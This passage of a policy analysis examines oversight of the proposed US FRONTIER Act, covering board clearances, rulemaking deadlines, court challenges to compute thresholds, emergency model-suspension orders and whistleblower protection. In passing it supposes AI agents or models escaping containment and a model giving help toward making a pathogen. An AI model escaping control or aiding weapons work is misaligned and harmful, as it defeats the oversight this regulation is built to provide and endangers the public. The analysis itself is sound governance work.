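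Appropriations would still have to cover the first year or two. The draft act required CAISI to set its fees through notice and comment, so it would have needed staff to write the fee rule before it could collect any fees.

### Clearances and closed sessions

Some of the evidence about weapons and cyberattacks is classified. Other evidence belongs to developers, or would help an attacker if it leaked. A mixed board has to decide how to handle evidence that only some members may see. SB 1047 made no arrangement for classified evidence, so its weapons expert might have known a decisive fact that the other eight members could not lawfully hear.

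Warner's U.S. Senate bill deals with this by requiring clearances for the whole board. The Secretary of Commerce has 60 days after each appointment to decide whether to restrict the member's access to classified information. The Secretary must also sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance, with access to specially protected intelligence where appropriate. A member who is refused a clearance, or whose access the Secretary restricts, must leave the board, and the board then fills the seat through its vacancy procedure.

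This approach lets all voting members see the same evidence, but it also gives the Secretary an easy way to remove a critic. The bill sets no criteria for a restriction and provides no appeal. Courts have rarely reviewed the merits of clearance decisions since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

Clearances are slow, too. A Top Secret investigation has recently taken around eight months, more than a fifth of a member's three-year term, though some members could get interim access sooner. Even a full Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to nuclear weapons design data, which the Energy Department protects under a separate system.

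The rule would exclude many foreign-born experts. Non-citizens generally can't get clearances. Naturalised Americans can, but close relatives abroad or a second passport can delay or prevent it. This would be a serious loss in AI. The think tank MacroPolo found that, in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, advises the UK institute and sits on the EU's scientific panel, but would almost certainly be ineligible for Warner's board.

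Security clearances create a different problem for open-source developers. A cleared person accepts a lifelong duty of secrecy and must submit some later writing for government review. A developer who learned of a flaw in their own software from a classified briefing might have to wait for officials' approval before publishing a fix, because the fix would reveal the flaw. Some of the best candidates might refuse a seat on those terms, leaving more seats for former officials and defence contractors.

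The bill also gives the Secretary very broad power to close the board's meetings. The Secretary can close any meeting that involves classified information, threat information, sensitive cyber vulnerabilities or proprietary business information. These grounds are sensible, although the last could cover almost any discussion of a developer's model. The Secretary can also close a meeting that involves any other information exempt from public-records law. That law exempts many internal documents written before a decision, so the Secretary could arguably close every discussion of a draft. The bill should require the board to publish its votes and an unclassified summary of each closed meeting.

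Giving security clearances to only some board members would keep more of the experts. The bill already allows subgroups, and a cleared subgroup could study the secret evidence and report a usable conclusion. For example, it could report that a model gave a novice substantial help with two of the five steps in making a weapon, without naming the steps. The other members would have to trust that report, so the subgroup should include people from outside both government and the AI companies. Congress would also have to drop the clause that removes members without clearances. For company secrets, a confidentiality agreement with penalties would usually be enough.

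### Whether 180 days is enough

The July FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for its first three sets of rules and for two confidential systems for reporting incidents and risks, which the Under Secretary must build. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule, and normally reviews it both as a draft and in final form. The calendar below assumes the act becomes law on 1 March 2027.

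| Step | Rushed | Finished by | Less rushed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Under Secretary, hire staff and write the drafts | 45 days | 15 April 2027 | 180 days | 28 August 2027 |
| White House review of the drafts | 30 days | 15 May 2027 | 90 days | 26 November 2027 |
| Public comment | 30 days | 14 June 2027 | 60 days | 25 January 2028 |
| Answer comments and revise | 45 days | 29 July 2027 | 120 days | 24 May 2028 |
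| White House review of the final rules | 30 days | 28 August 2027 | 90 days | 22 August 2028 |

The rushed calendar meets the deadline exactly, but it leaves six weeks to create an office and write all the drafts. The slower calendar takes 540 days, three times the limit, and may still be optimistic, since the 16 federal rules GAO examined in 2009 took about four years on average.

Four comparable rules had very different results:

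| Rule | Clock started | Draft published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rules on auditors' independence | 30 July 2002 | 2 December 2002 | Adopted on 22 January 2003, after 176 days |
| Homeland Security rules for chemical plants | 4 October 2006 | 28 December 2006 | Interim rule published on 9 April 2007, after 187 days |
| Cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure | 15 March 2022 | 4 April 2024 | Missed its October 2025 deadline |
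| Commerce Department reporting rule for AI developers | 30 October 2023 | 11 September 2024 | Never finished |

The SEC's rules show that 180 days is possible even for rules about auditors. But the SEC had experienced staff, had revised its rules on the same subject two years earlier, and did not need White House approval. The Commerce Department's own AI rule is a more worrying precedent. The draft alone took more than ten months, even though it dealt with regular reports from developers, a simpler matter than licensing auditors.

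Delay would also postpone the adequacy assessments, because the deadline for hiring an IVO depends on the date of the first licence. On the slower calendar, that deadline might not fall until November 2029.

Models change much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had GPT-5.6 ready by July, even though the government delayed it. At one release every three months, a developer would release two models during a 180-day rulemaking and six during the slower one. Minimum testing requirements could therefore be out of date before they take effect. The delay matters little for a rule that bars auditors from owning a client's shares, which will be just as sensible a year later.

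### Faster ways to make rules

Congress could order the agency to issue interim rules that bind companies immediately, and to take comments afterwards. That is how Homeland Security regulated chemical plants so quickly. But companies then have to comply with a rule that may soon change, and an agency is less likely to reconsider a rule already in force. Homeland Security was also slow to apply its rules. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 security plans. An AI agency would have far fewer plans to review, but each would be harder to judge.

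Federal law already lets an agency skip the comment period for "good cause", when waiting would be impracticable or against the public interest, and the FRONTIER Act would keep this exception. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted its use for a vaccination rule that the government wanted in force before winter. But courts usually read the exception narrowly and rarely accept a statutory deadline alone as good cause. An attack by escaped AI agents might justify an emergency rule on containment, but would be unlikely to justify one on auditors' qualifications. If a court found no good cause, it could strike down the rule, and the agency would have to start again.

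Default rules in the statute would be safer. A default audit standard could apply from a fixed date until the agency replaced it, and would be as useful at the start as when a board lacks a quorum. Congress could begin by extending the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests, which already covers compliance auditors, to IVOs. Legislators would have to settle details that the agency's staff know more about, and a poor default could last for years if the agency never acted. But developers would know their duties from the start, and the Under Secretary could no longer suspend the scheme by doing nothing.

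The agency could also incorporate an existing standard by reference, as federal regulators often do for building materials and electrical equipment. This saves drafting time, but the law generally lets a regulator adopt only a particular edition, so adopting a newer one takes another rulemaking. The agency would also give up some control to whoever wrote the standard, and it would have few finished ones to choose from.

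The best method depends on the rule. Rules on auditors' independence, access and record-keeping could go into the statute as defaults, since other industries have tested such rules for decades. Minimum requirements for adequacy assessments need public comment more, because nobody has much experience with them. The agency could issue those as interim rules that expire on a fixed date, perhaps 18 months later, so that it would have to answer the comments and publish a better version by then.

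## How courts, Congress, the President and the public check the agency

An agency can regulate too much or too little, and most of the usual checks guard only against the first. A court can strike down an unlawful rule and Congress can repeal an unpopular one, but getting an unwilling agency to write a good rule is much harder.

| Check | What triggers it | What it can change | How long it takes | Can it force action? |
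|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court review | A lawsuit by someone the rule harms | Strikes the rule down or sends it back | Often one to three years with appeals | Only if a statute requires a specific act |
| Repeal by Congress | A vote of both chambers and the President's signature | Cancels the whole rule | Weeks to months | No |
| Spending laws | The yearly budget | Funds or blocks particular work | A year at a time | Rarely |
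| White House review | A significant draft rule | Delays, alters or stops it | Up to 90 days per review, sometimes longer | Yes, if the President wants action |
| Public comment | A draft rule | Creates objections the agency must answer | Usually 30 to 60 days | No |
| Records request | A request from anyone | Releases documents | 20 working days in law, often months in practice | No |
| State attorneys general | A developer's breach of the law | Fines and court orders against the developer | Often years | No, but they can act without the agency |

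### What a court can review

For forty years, a federal court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive. When a statute clearly leaves a choice to the agency, the court checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons.

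The July FRONTIER Act raises questions of both agency discretion and statutory meaning. Under the House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary sets each threshold at the level he or she "determines is best calculated" to cover dangerous developers and leave out the rest. That wording leaves the number to the Under Secretary, so *Loper Bright* changes little. But a court would decide without deference whether a power to "increase" a threshold includes the power to undo an earlier increase, because that is a question of meaning. The court would also have to interpret the clause's cross-references, which use letters although the bill numbers its definitions. The letters match the numbers if each is read as its position in the alphabet, so the discrepancy should not invalidate a rule.

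When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court kept that lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and the threshold clause should pass it easily because it states a purpose and lists factors. The "major questions" doctrine is a bigger threat. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political importance. In February 2026 the Court held that a 1977 emergency law letting the President "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on this doctrine. The doctrine would probably defeat an Under Secretary who used the power over safety frameworks to ban the release of model weights, but not one who raised a compute threshold fivefold.

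Courts also strike down rules that an agency has not properly explained. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The Supreme Court threw out the repeal because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Opponents of a looser AI rule could cite the case because it applies the same standard to repealing a rule as to issuing one. But the Court also held that year, in a case about nuclear waste, that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

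A lawsuit could also leave an unintended gap in regulation. Developers might argue that forcing them to publish safety assessments violates their freedom of speech. If they won, the court could strike down the federal reporting duties but leave the July bill's ban on new state duties in place, because the bill has no clause that voids one if the other is struck down.

### A lawsuit over a higher threshold

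Suppose the Under Secretary publishes a final rule on 1 March 2029 that raises the act's compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The rule can take effect on 28 August at the earliest. Developer A's only frontier model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the rule will release A from the act. Developer B's best model took 8 × 10²⁶, so B stays covered. A safety group has test results suggesting that A's model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. B thinks the threshold should be 10²⁷.

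The safety group may struggle to show that it can sue. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the rule causes and a court can fix. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to looser rules on an abortion drug because the doctors and groups who sued had not shown such an injury. A group can't create the required injury by spending money to oppose a rule.

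A small risk to everyone is hard to use as grounds for a lawsuit. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, because expert evidence predicted that two to four of its nearly half a million members would get skin cancer as a result. Nobody could produce a comparable estimate for a pandemic that starts with an AI model.

The group's better argument is that it has lost information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that, on their reading of the law, an organisation had to publish. Once the new threshold applies, A no longer has to publish a report on each new model, so a group that relied on those reports for its research has lost something specific. A state attorney general who received A's incident reports would be an even stronger plaintiff, because the state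 would lose both the reports and the power to sue A under the act.

B has no such difficulty, since the rule regulates it directly, but the remedy could hurt it. If the court strikes down the rule, the threshold goes back to 10²⁶, which may bring more of B's models under the act. B would therefore ask the court to send the rule back for a better explanation but leave it in force. B could also petition the Under Secretary to raise the threshold further, but courts rarely overturn a refusal that comes with reasons.

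| | Safety group or state | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Loses reports it would otherwise receive | Has duties it wants to escape |
| Main argument | The rule ignores test results and better algorithms, and so exempts a dangerous model | The rule still covers models that present no catastrophic risk |
| Preferred result | The threshold returns to 10²⁶ | The new threshold stays while the agency reconsiders |

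Both arguments rest on the same sentence of the bill, which requires the Under Secretary to cover models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. No single compute figure can do that perfectly, so each side will always find a model that is wrongly covered or wrongly excluded. The rule should survive a challenge if, in the published reasons, the Under Secretary compares several possible figures, estimates how many models each would cover, and addresses the test results on A's model. A rule justified only by the growth of the industry would probably fail.

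The old threshold applies until 28 August. The group can use those six months to ask the court to postpone the rule during the lawsuit. It must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. If the court refuses, A's duties end on 28 August. A could still face penalties for earlier violations, because the bill applies a new threshold only to obligations that arise after the threshold takes effect.

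If the group finally won in March 2031, the court would normally restore the threshold of 10²⁶. By then A could have released six more models, one every three months, without publishing any risk assessments. States could not have imposed their own requirement in the meantime, because the July text bans new state duties for all AI developers, including those that a higher threshold exempts.

A win for the agency might not end challenges to the rule either. Challengers generally have six years to sue over a rule, and since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that period starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff. A developer founded in 2034 could still challenge the 2029 rule.

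### Repeal, money and reports to Congress

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new rule by a simple majority in each chamber, without the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement. Members must act within a set number of days, and the President must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto. Presidents seldom agree to cancel their own officials' rules, so the law is most useful just after a change of administration. Congress used it once before 2017 and has cancelled dozens of rules since.

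Repeal under this law is a crude remedy because Congress can only cancel the whole rule, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a new statute allows it. If Congress cancelled the minimum requirements for safety frameworks over one objectionable clause, the Under Secretary would still have to write new requirements but would have to guess how different they must be.

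Congress must pass an ordinary law to specify anything more precisely, and it may fail to. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Taking power back from an agency is even harder. Justice Gorsuch has warned that a President would probably veto a bill that did this, so Congress might need two-thirds of each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of *Trump v. Slaughter*.

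Congress can also use the budget, for instance by barring the Commerce Department from spending money on a particular rule for a year. It is less able to make an administration spend money. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued, and indicated that private groups probably could not enforce the 1974 law against withholding funds.

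The FRONTIER Act requires several reports that should help Congress notice problems:

| Report | First due | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary's threshold review | Within two years | Whether an increase is warranted, and why | Whether the threshold is already too high |
| Under Secretary's yearly report | 1 January 2028 | Anonymised totals on safety incidents | Missed deadlines, licences and fines |
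| Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, yearly | One year after enactment | How many IVOs exist, their capacity and their independence | Whether their assessments are any good |

The GAO reports are the most promising because the Under Secretary doesn't write them. If the act became law on 1 March 2027 and the licensing rules took until August 2028, GAO would have to tell Congress in its first report that no licensed auditors existed. The incident report may lack detail because, with about five very large developers, readers could often guess whose model was involved, which would give the Under Secretary a reason to remove information. Congress could improve the incident report with little effort by adding a list of every statutory deadline and whether the office met it.

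Expiry dates are the only check that makes Congress itself revisit the subject. The Great American AI Act draft set a three-year limit, but if Congress had been deadlocked when it ran out, the centre would have closed even if it was working well. The July FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. A compromise would be to let only the riskiest powers, such as emergency suspension, expire and to keep the auditing and reporting duties permanent.

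### White House review

The White House has 90 days to review each rule, but the head of the agency can ask for an extension with no fixed end. An AI office in the Commerce Department would face this review from the start.

Independent commissions used to be exempt from White House review of their rules, but on 18 February 2025 President Trump ordered them to submit their significant rules, except those on the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order also binds all executive branch employees to the President's and the Attorney General's readings of the law, and lets the budget office set performance standards for commission heads and adjust how fast their agencies may spend. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss commissioners who disobey. An AI commission would therefore have little more freedom than an Under Secretary in writing its rules.

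Other executive orders make it harder to add rules than to remove them. An order of January 2025 requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, though it exempts national security rules. A higher coverage threshold would probably count as deregulation and pass easily, while new audit requirements would need offsets or an exemption. Defense One (2026) reported that the June 2026 order on early government access to models also forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products. An executive order can't override a statute, but it can direct how an official uses discretion. An Under Secretary bound by the June order would be unlikely to read a vague phrase like "corrective action" as a power to hold back a model.

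White House reviewers can spot a conflict between, say, the Commerce Department's testing rules and the NSA's, and they make agencies estimate costs. They can also push a slow agency to act. In 2001 the White House publicly urged the FDA to finish a stalled rule on labelling trans fats, and the FDA issued it in 2003. Such pressure is the quickest way to get a rule out of a passive agency, but it works only when the President wants the rule.

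### Comments, meetings and records

Besides building a record for court, public comments can change a bill before anyone introduces it. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June discussion draft because it would have overridden too much state law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, the group now supports the bill because the sponsors responded by narrowing the clause that overrides state law, leaving intact state power over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. The text did change, though a sponsor has an obvious interest in presenting the process favorably.

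Whether open-meeting laws apply depends on the agency's form. The federal Sunshine Act of 1976 covers agencies run by a group of members, most of whom the President has appointed with the Senate's consent. A commission of this kind would have to announce its meetings and usually hold them in public. The Act would not cover an agency run by a single Under Secretary, who could make decisions in private. The expert panels on auditors' licences would probably count as federal advisory committees, which must also meet in public unless an exception applies. California's open-meeting law would have covered the state's Board of Frontier Models and required ten days' notice of each agenda.

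Records requests would reveal little about audits, because the FRONTIER Act exempts IVO reports and their supporting materials from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The exemption may have a drafting flaw. FOIA has an exception for records that other laws keep secret, and since 2009 any new statute that relies on this exception has had to cite its specific paragraph. The bill cites only the section. A requester could argue that this makes the exemption ineffective, though a court would probably follow its plain purpose.

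The exemption also doesn't mention state law. A state attorney general who receives a copy of an assessment may have to answer requests for it under the state's records act. Most of these acts protect trade secrets and open investigations, but they differ, and a developer would worry about the one that requires the most disclosure. Congress should settle this in the federal act, preferably by protecting the secret material that states hold and leaving the auditor's conclusions open to requests.

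### State attorneys general

State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports, summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of models, and IVO reports. They could also sue developers for the same daily fines the federal government can seek and ask a court to order compliance. For example, if a developer failed to report an escaped model within the required 72 hours and the Under Secretary did nothing, California or Texas could sue.

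States could also use this power to challenge redactions. The bill's dispute procedure ends with the Under Secretary, who might side with the developer. But publishing an overly redacted IVO report also violates the publication duty, which is punishable by a fine, so a state could apparently go directly to court. The court might want to hear the Under Secretary's view first.

The federal Attorney General can take over a state's case. A state normally has to give notice before it sues, and the Attorney General may then join the case. If the Attorney General brings a separate case over the same violations, the state's case stops and resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue over a 30-day violation worth up to $30 million, settle for $1 million, and argue that the settlement bound the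 states. Congress could prevent this by requiring a judge to approve any settlement after hearing from the states involved.

States also depend on the Under Secretary, the official they are supposed to back up, to be able to opt in. Attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write regulations on how to do it. If the Under Secretary wrote none, a developer would argue that no state had validly opted in. Adding a sentence to the bill that lets states opt in by letter would remove the doubt.

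States would keep their general laws in any case. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, and Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. These cases can proceed without a federal agency's help. They could also let one state's courts limit a model that the whole country uses, which is the over-regulation developers fear most from state enforcement.

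### Emergency orders

Mistakes in using the power to suspend a model would do the most harm. A needless suspension could cut off millions of users and let competitors overtake the developer, while failing to suspend a dangerous model could allow mass deaths. Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, who must find that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons.

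An order can be narrow. For example, it might stop one group of customers from using a model for biology, or allow the model to run only with a certain safeguard. It also covers fine-tuned versions and, in most cases, later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer can't avoid the order by renaming or distilling the model. But it binds only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't stop strangers who had already downloaded an open model's weights from using them.

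The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy and the preliminary reasons |
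| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary's decision is due, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, with full written findings |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final one |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing on the first day. The Secretary must then decide by day 31, and the order lapses seven days after the decision. The Secretary chooses the hearing officer and must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing, a term the bill doesn't define. In federal contracting, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard.

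#### Court review of an order

A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary must rescind an order once the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to do so within 14 days.

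The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final order. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, apparently no court ever rules on whether it was justified. For a developer that releases a model every three months, 45 days is half a release cycle. A Secretary could use a provisional order to punish a company the administration dislikes, although the bill forbids a second one on the same facts.

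The bill preserves some constitutional claims, but its wording covers only challenges to section 8 itself or to the Secretary's authority. It might not cover a company's claim that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish it for its political views. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so a judge would probably hear the case, perhaps after weeks of argument over whether the court could.

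One reason to keep judges out early is that the evidence may be incomplete and secret, and a judge who guessed wrong could put a dangerous model back online. But Congress could allow a deferential review within two weeks and keep the order in force until the court decided. That would reduce safety only slightly and make a politically motivated order much riskier for the Secretary.

#### Advice the Secretary can ignore

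The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but doesn't need that official's agreement. This gives the decision to someone with more political authority and less technical knowledge. The bill doesn't require the Under Secretary's advice to be written down or sent to Congress. If it did, a court reviewing an order would know whether the government's specialists had supported it.

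Under the bill's rule on technical evidence, if the Secretary has published methods for judging imminent risk, the full finding must include an assessment that applies them. This discourages the Secretary from publishing methods, because a Secretary who publishes none avoids this work. Congress should require the Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date, with an exception for urgent provisional orders.

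Section 8 also restrains the President. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary describes it as the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A President could still cite another ground, such as export control. The section would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill that two House members introduced on the same day. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), that bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. If both bills passed as written, the FRONTIER Act could block that power, because it recognises other authorities only if they expressly refer to section 8.

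All these limits apply only when the Secretary acts. When an IVO sends its 72-hour warning of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary has no deadline to respond and doesn't have to tell Congress about a warning that led to no order. Transport safety is a better model because the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board. For an imminent AI risk, the reply should come within two or three days, with a copy to Congress. The Secretary could still refuse to act, but would have to sign the refusal.

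### Making a passive agency act

A federal court can order an agency to take action it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific acts that the law requires. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. These rulings apply to the July FRONTIER Act as follows.

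| If the government fails to | Could a court order it to act? |
|---|---|
| Write the rules due within 180 days | Yes, but it would leave most of the content to the Under Secretary |
| Publish a threshold review every two years | Yes, but not a review with a particular result |
| License a first IVO | Perhaps, if a qualified applicant has waited unreasonably long |
| Lower a threshold | No, because the Under Secretary has no power to do so |
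| Fine a developer | No, though an opted-in state could sue the developer |
| Suspend a dangerous model | Almost certainly not |

The best plaintiff in a case about late licensing rules would be a firm that wanted to become an IVO, because it would be losing business every month. That is a much clearer injury than a safety group could show. Even so, judges often give a late agency more time, especially if it has few staff and other urgent work.

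The history of an SEC disclosure rule shows how badly these checks can work. In 2010 Congress gave the SEC 270 days to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The SEC adopted a rule in August 2012, about 16 months late, and a court struck it down in 2013. The charity Oxfam sued over the delay in replacing it, and in 2015 a judge ordered the SEC to produce a faster schedule. The SEC adopted a second rule in 2016, but Congress cancelled it less than eight months later, in February 2017. The SEC adopted a third, much weaker rule in December 2020.

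Statutory defaults enforce deadlines better than lawsuits do because they take effect without anyone suing. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the last standards were not ready by 8 May 1990, companies could not bury the remaining untreated waste. The agency finished the standards that day. Companies wanted them too, because the default would have been worse for them.

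The FRONTIER Act already imposes some duties that don't depend on the Under Secretary, such as the one-year deadline for large developers to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor. The duty to report incidents does depend on the Under Secretary, because developers must send reports "through the mechanism" that the Under Secretary is supposed to build. If that mechanism didn't exist, a developer could say it had nowhere to report. The act should name an ordinary mailing address as a fallback.

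The bill contains one strong default, probably by accident. After the first year, a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model without filing a registration statement in the form the Under Secretary prescribes. If the Under Secretary prescribed no form, every large developer would technically be breaking the law, so the companies would demand one. The penalty is only $10,000 a day, which they could easily afford, but their lawyers would not want to leave the violation unresolved.

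A similar default could apply to IVOs. If the Under Secretary had licensed none within 18 months, each very large developer would have to undergo an adequacy assessment by a GAO-selected auditor, under strict standards set in the statute. Developers might then press for the licensing rules instead of benefiting from the delay.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Many of these checks depend on someone outside the company knowing what happens inside it. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public, including a developer's employee, report a safety incident confidentially, but it does not stop the developer from firing that employee. The June discussion draft included protections for employees across the AI industry that they could not sign away, but the sponsors left these out in July. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public,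 so an employee could risk being fired over a report that nobody reviews.

California gives employees more protection. SB 53 requires companies to create confidential channels for safety concerns and protects employees against retaliation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The main protections cover only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found hidden test results would have to rely on weaker general laws. SB 53's protections would probably survive the July bill's limits on state law, which concern reports by developers and auditors rather than by their staff.

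The same protection should extend to people at IVOs and their subcontractors, who may see a warning softened before it reaches the government. The agency's own staff would know if the Secretary had shelved an IVO's alert. Existing federal law protects most civil servants who report a serious danger to public safety, but not political appointees.

Some developers will worry that employees could leak trade secrets or use a safety complaint as leverage in an ordinary dispute. Congress can limit these risks by protecting reports to the agency, Congress and state attorneys general, but not the publication of model weights or weapons information. It could also pay for good reports, as the SEC does by giving whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with more than $1 million in penalties. At those rates, an AI employee who reported a hidden incident would receive between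 $3 million and $9 million from a $30 million fine. That might be enough to persuade someone to report even if they risked losing unvested shares worth far more than a year's salary.
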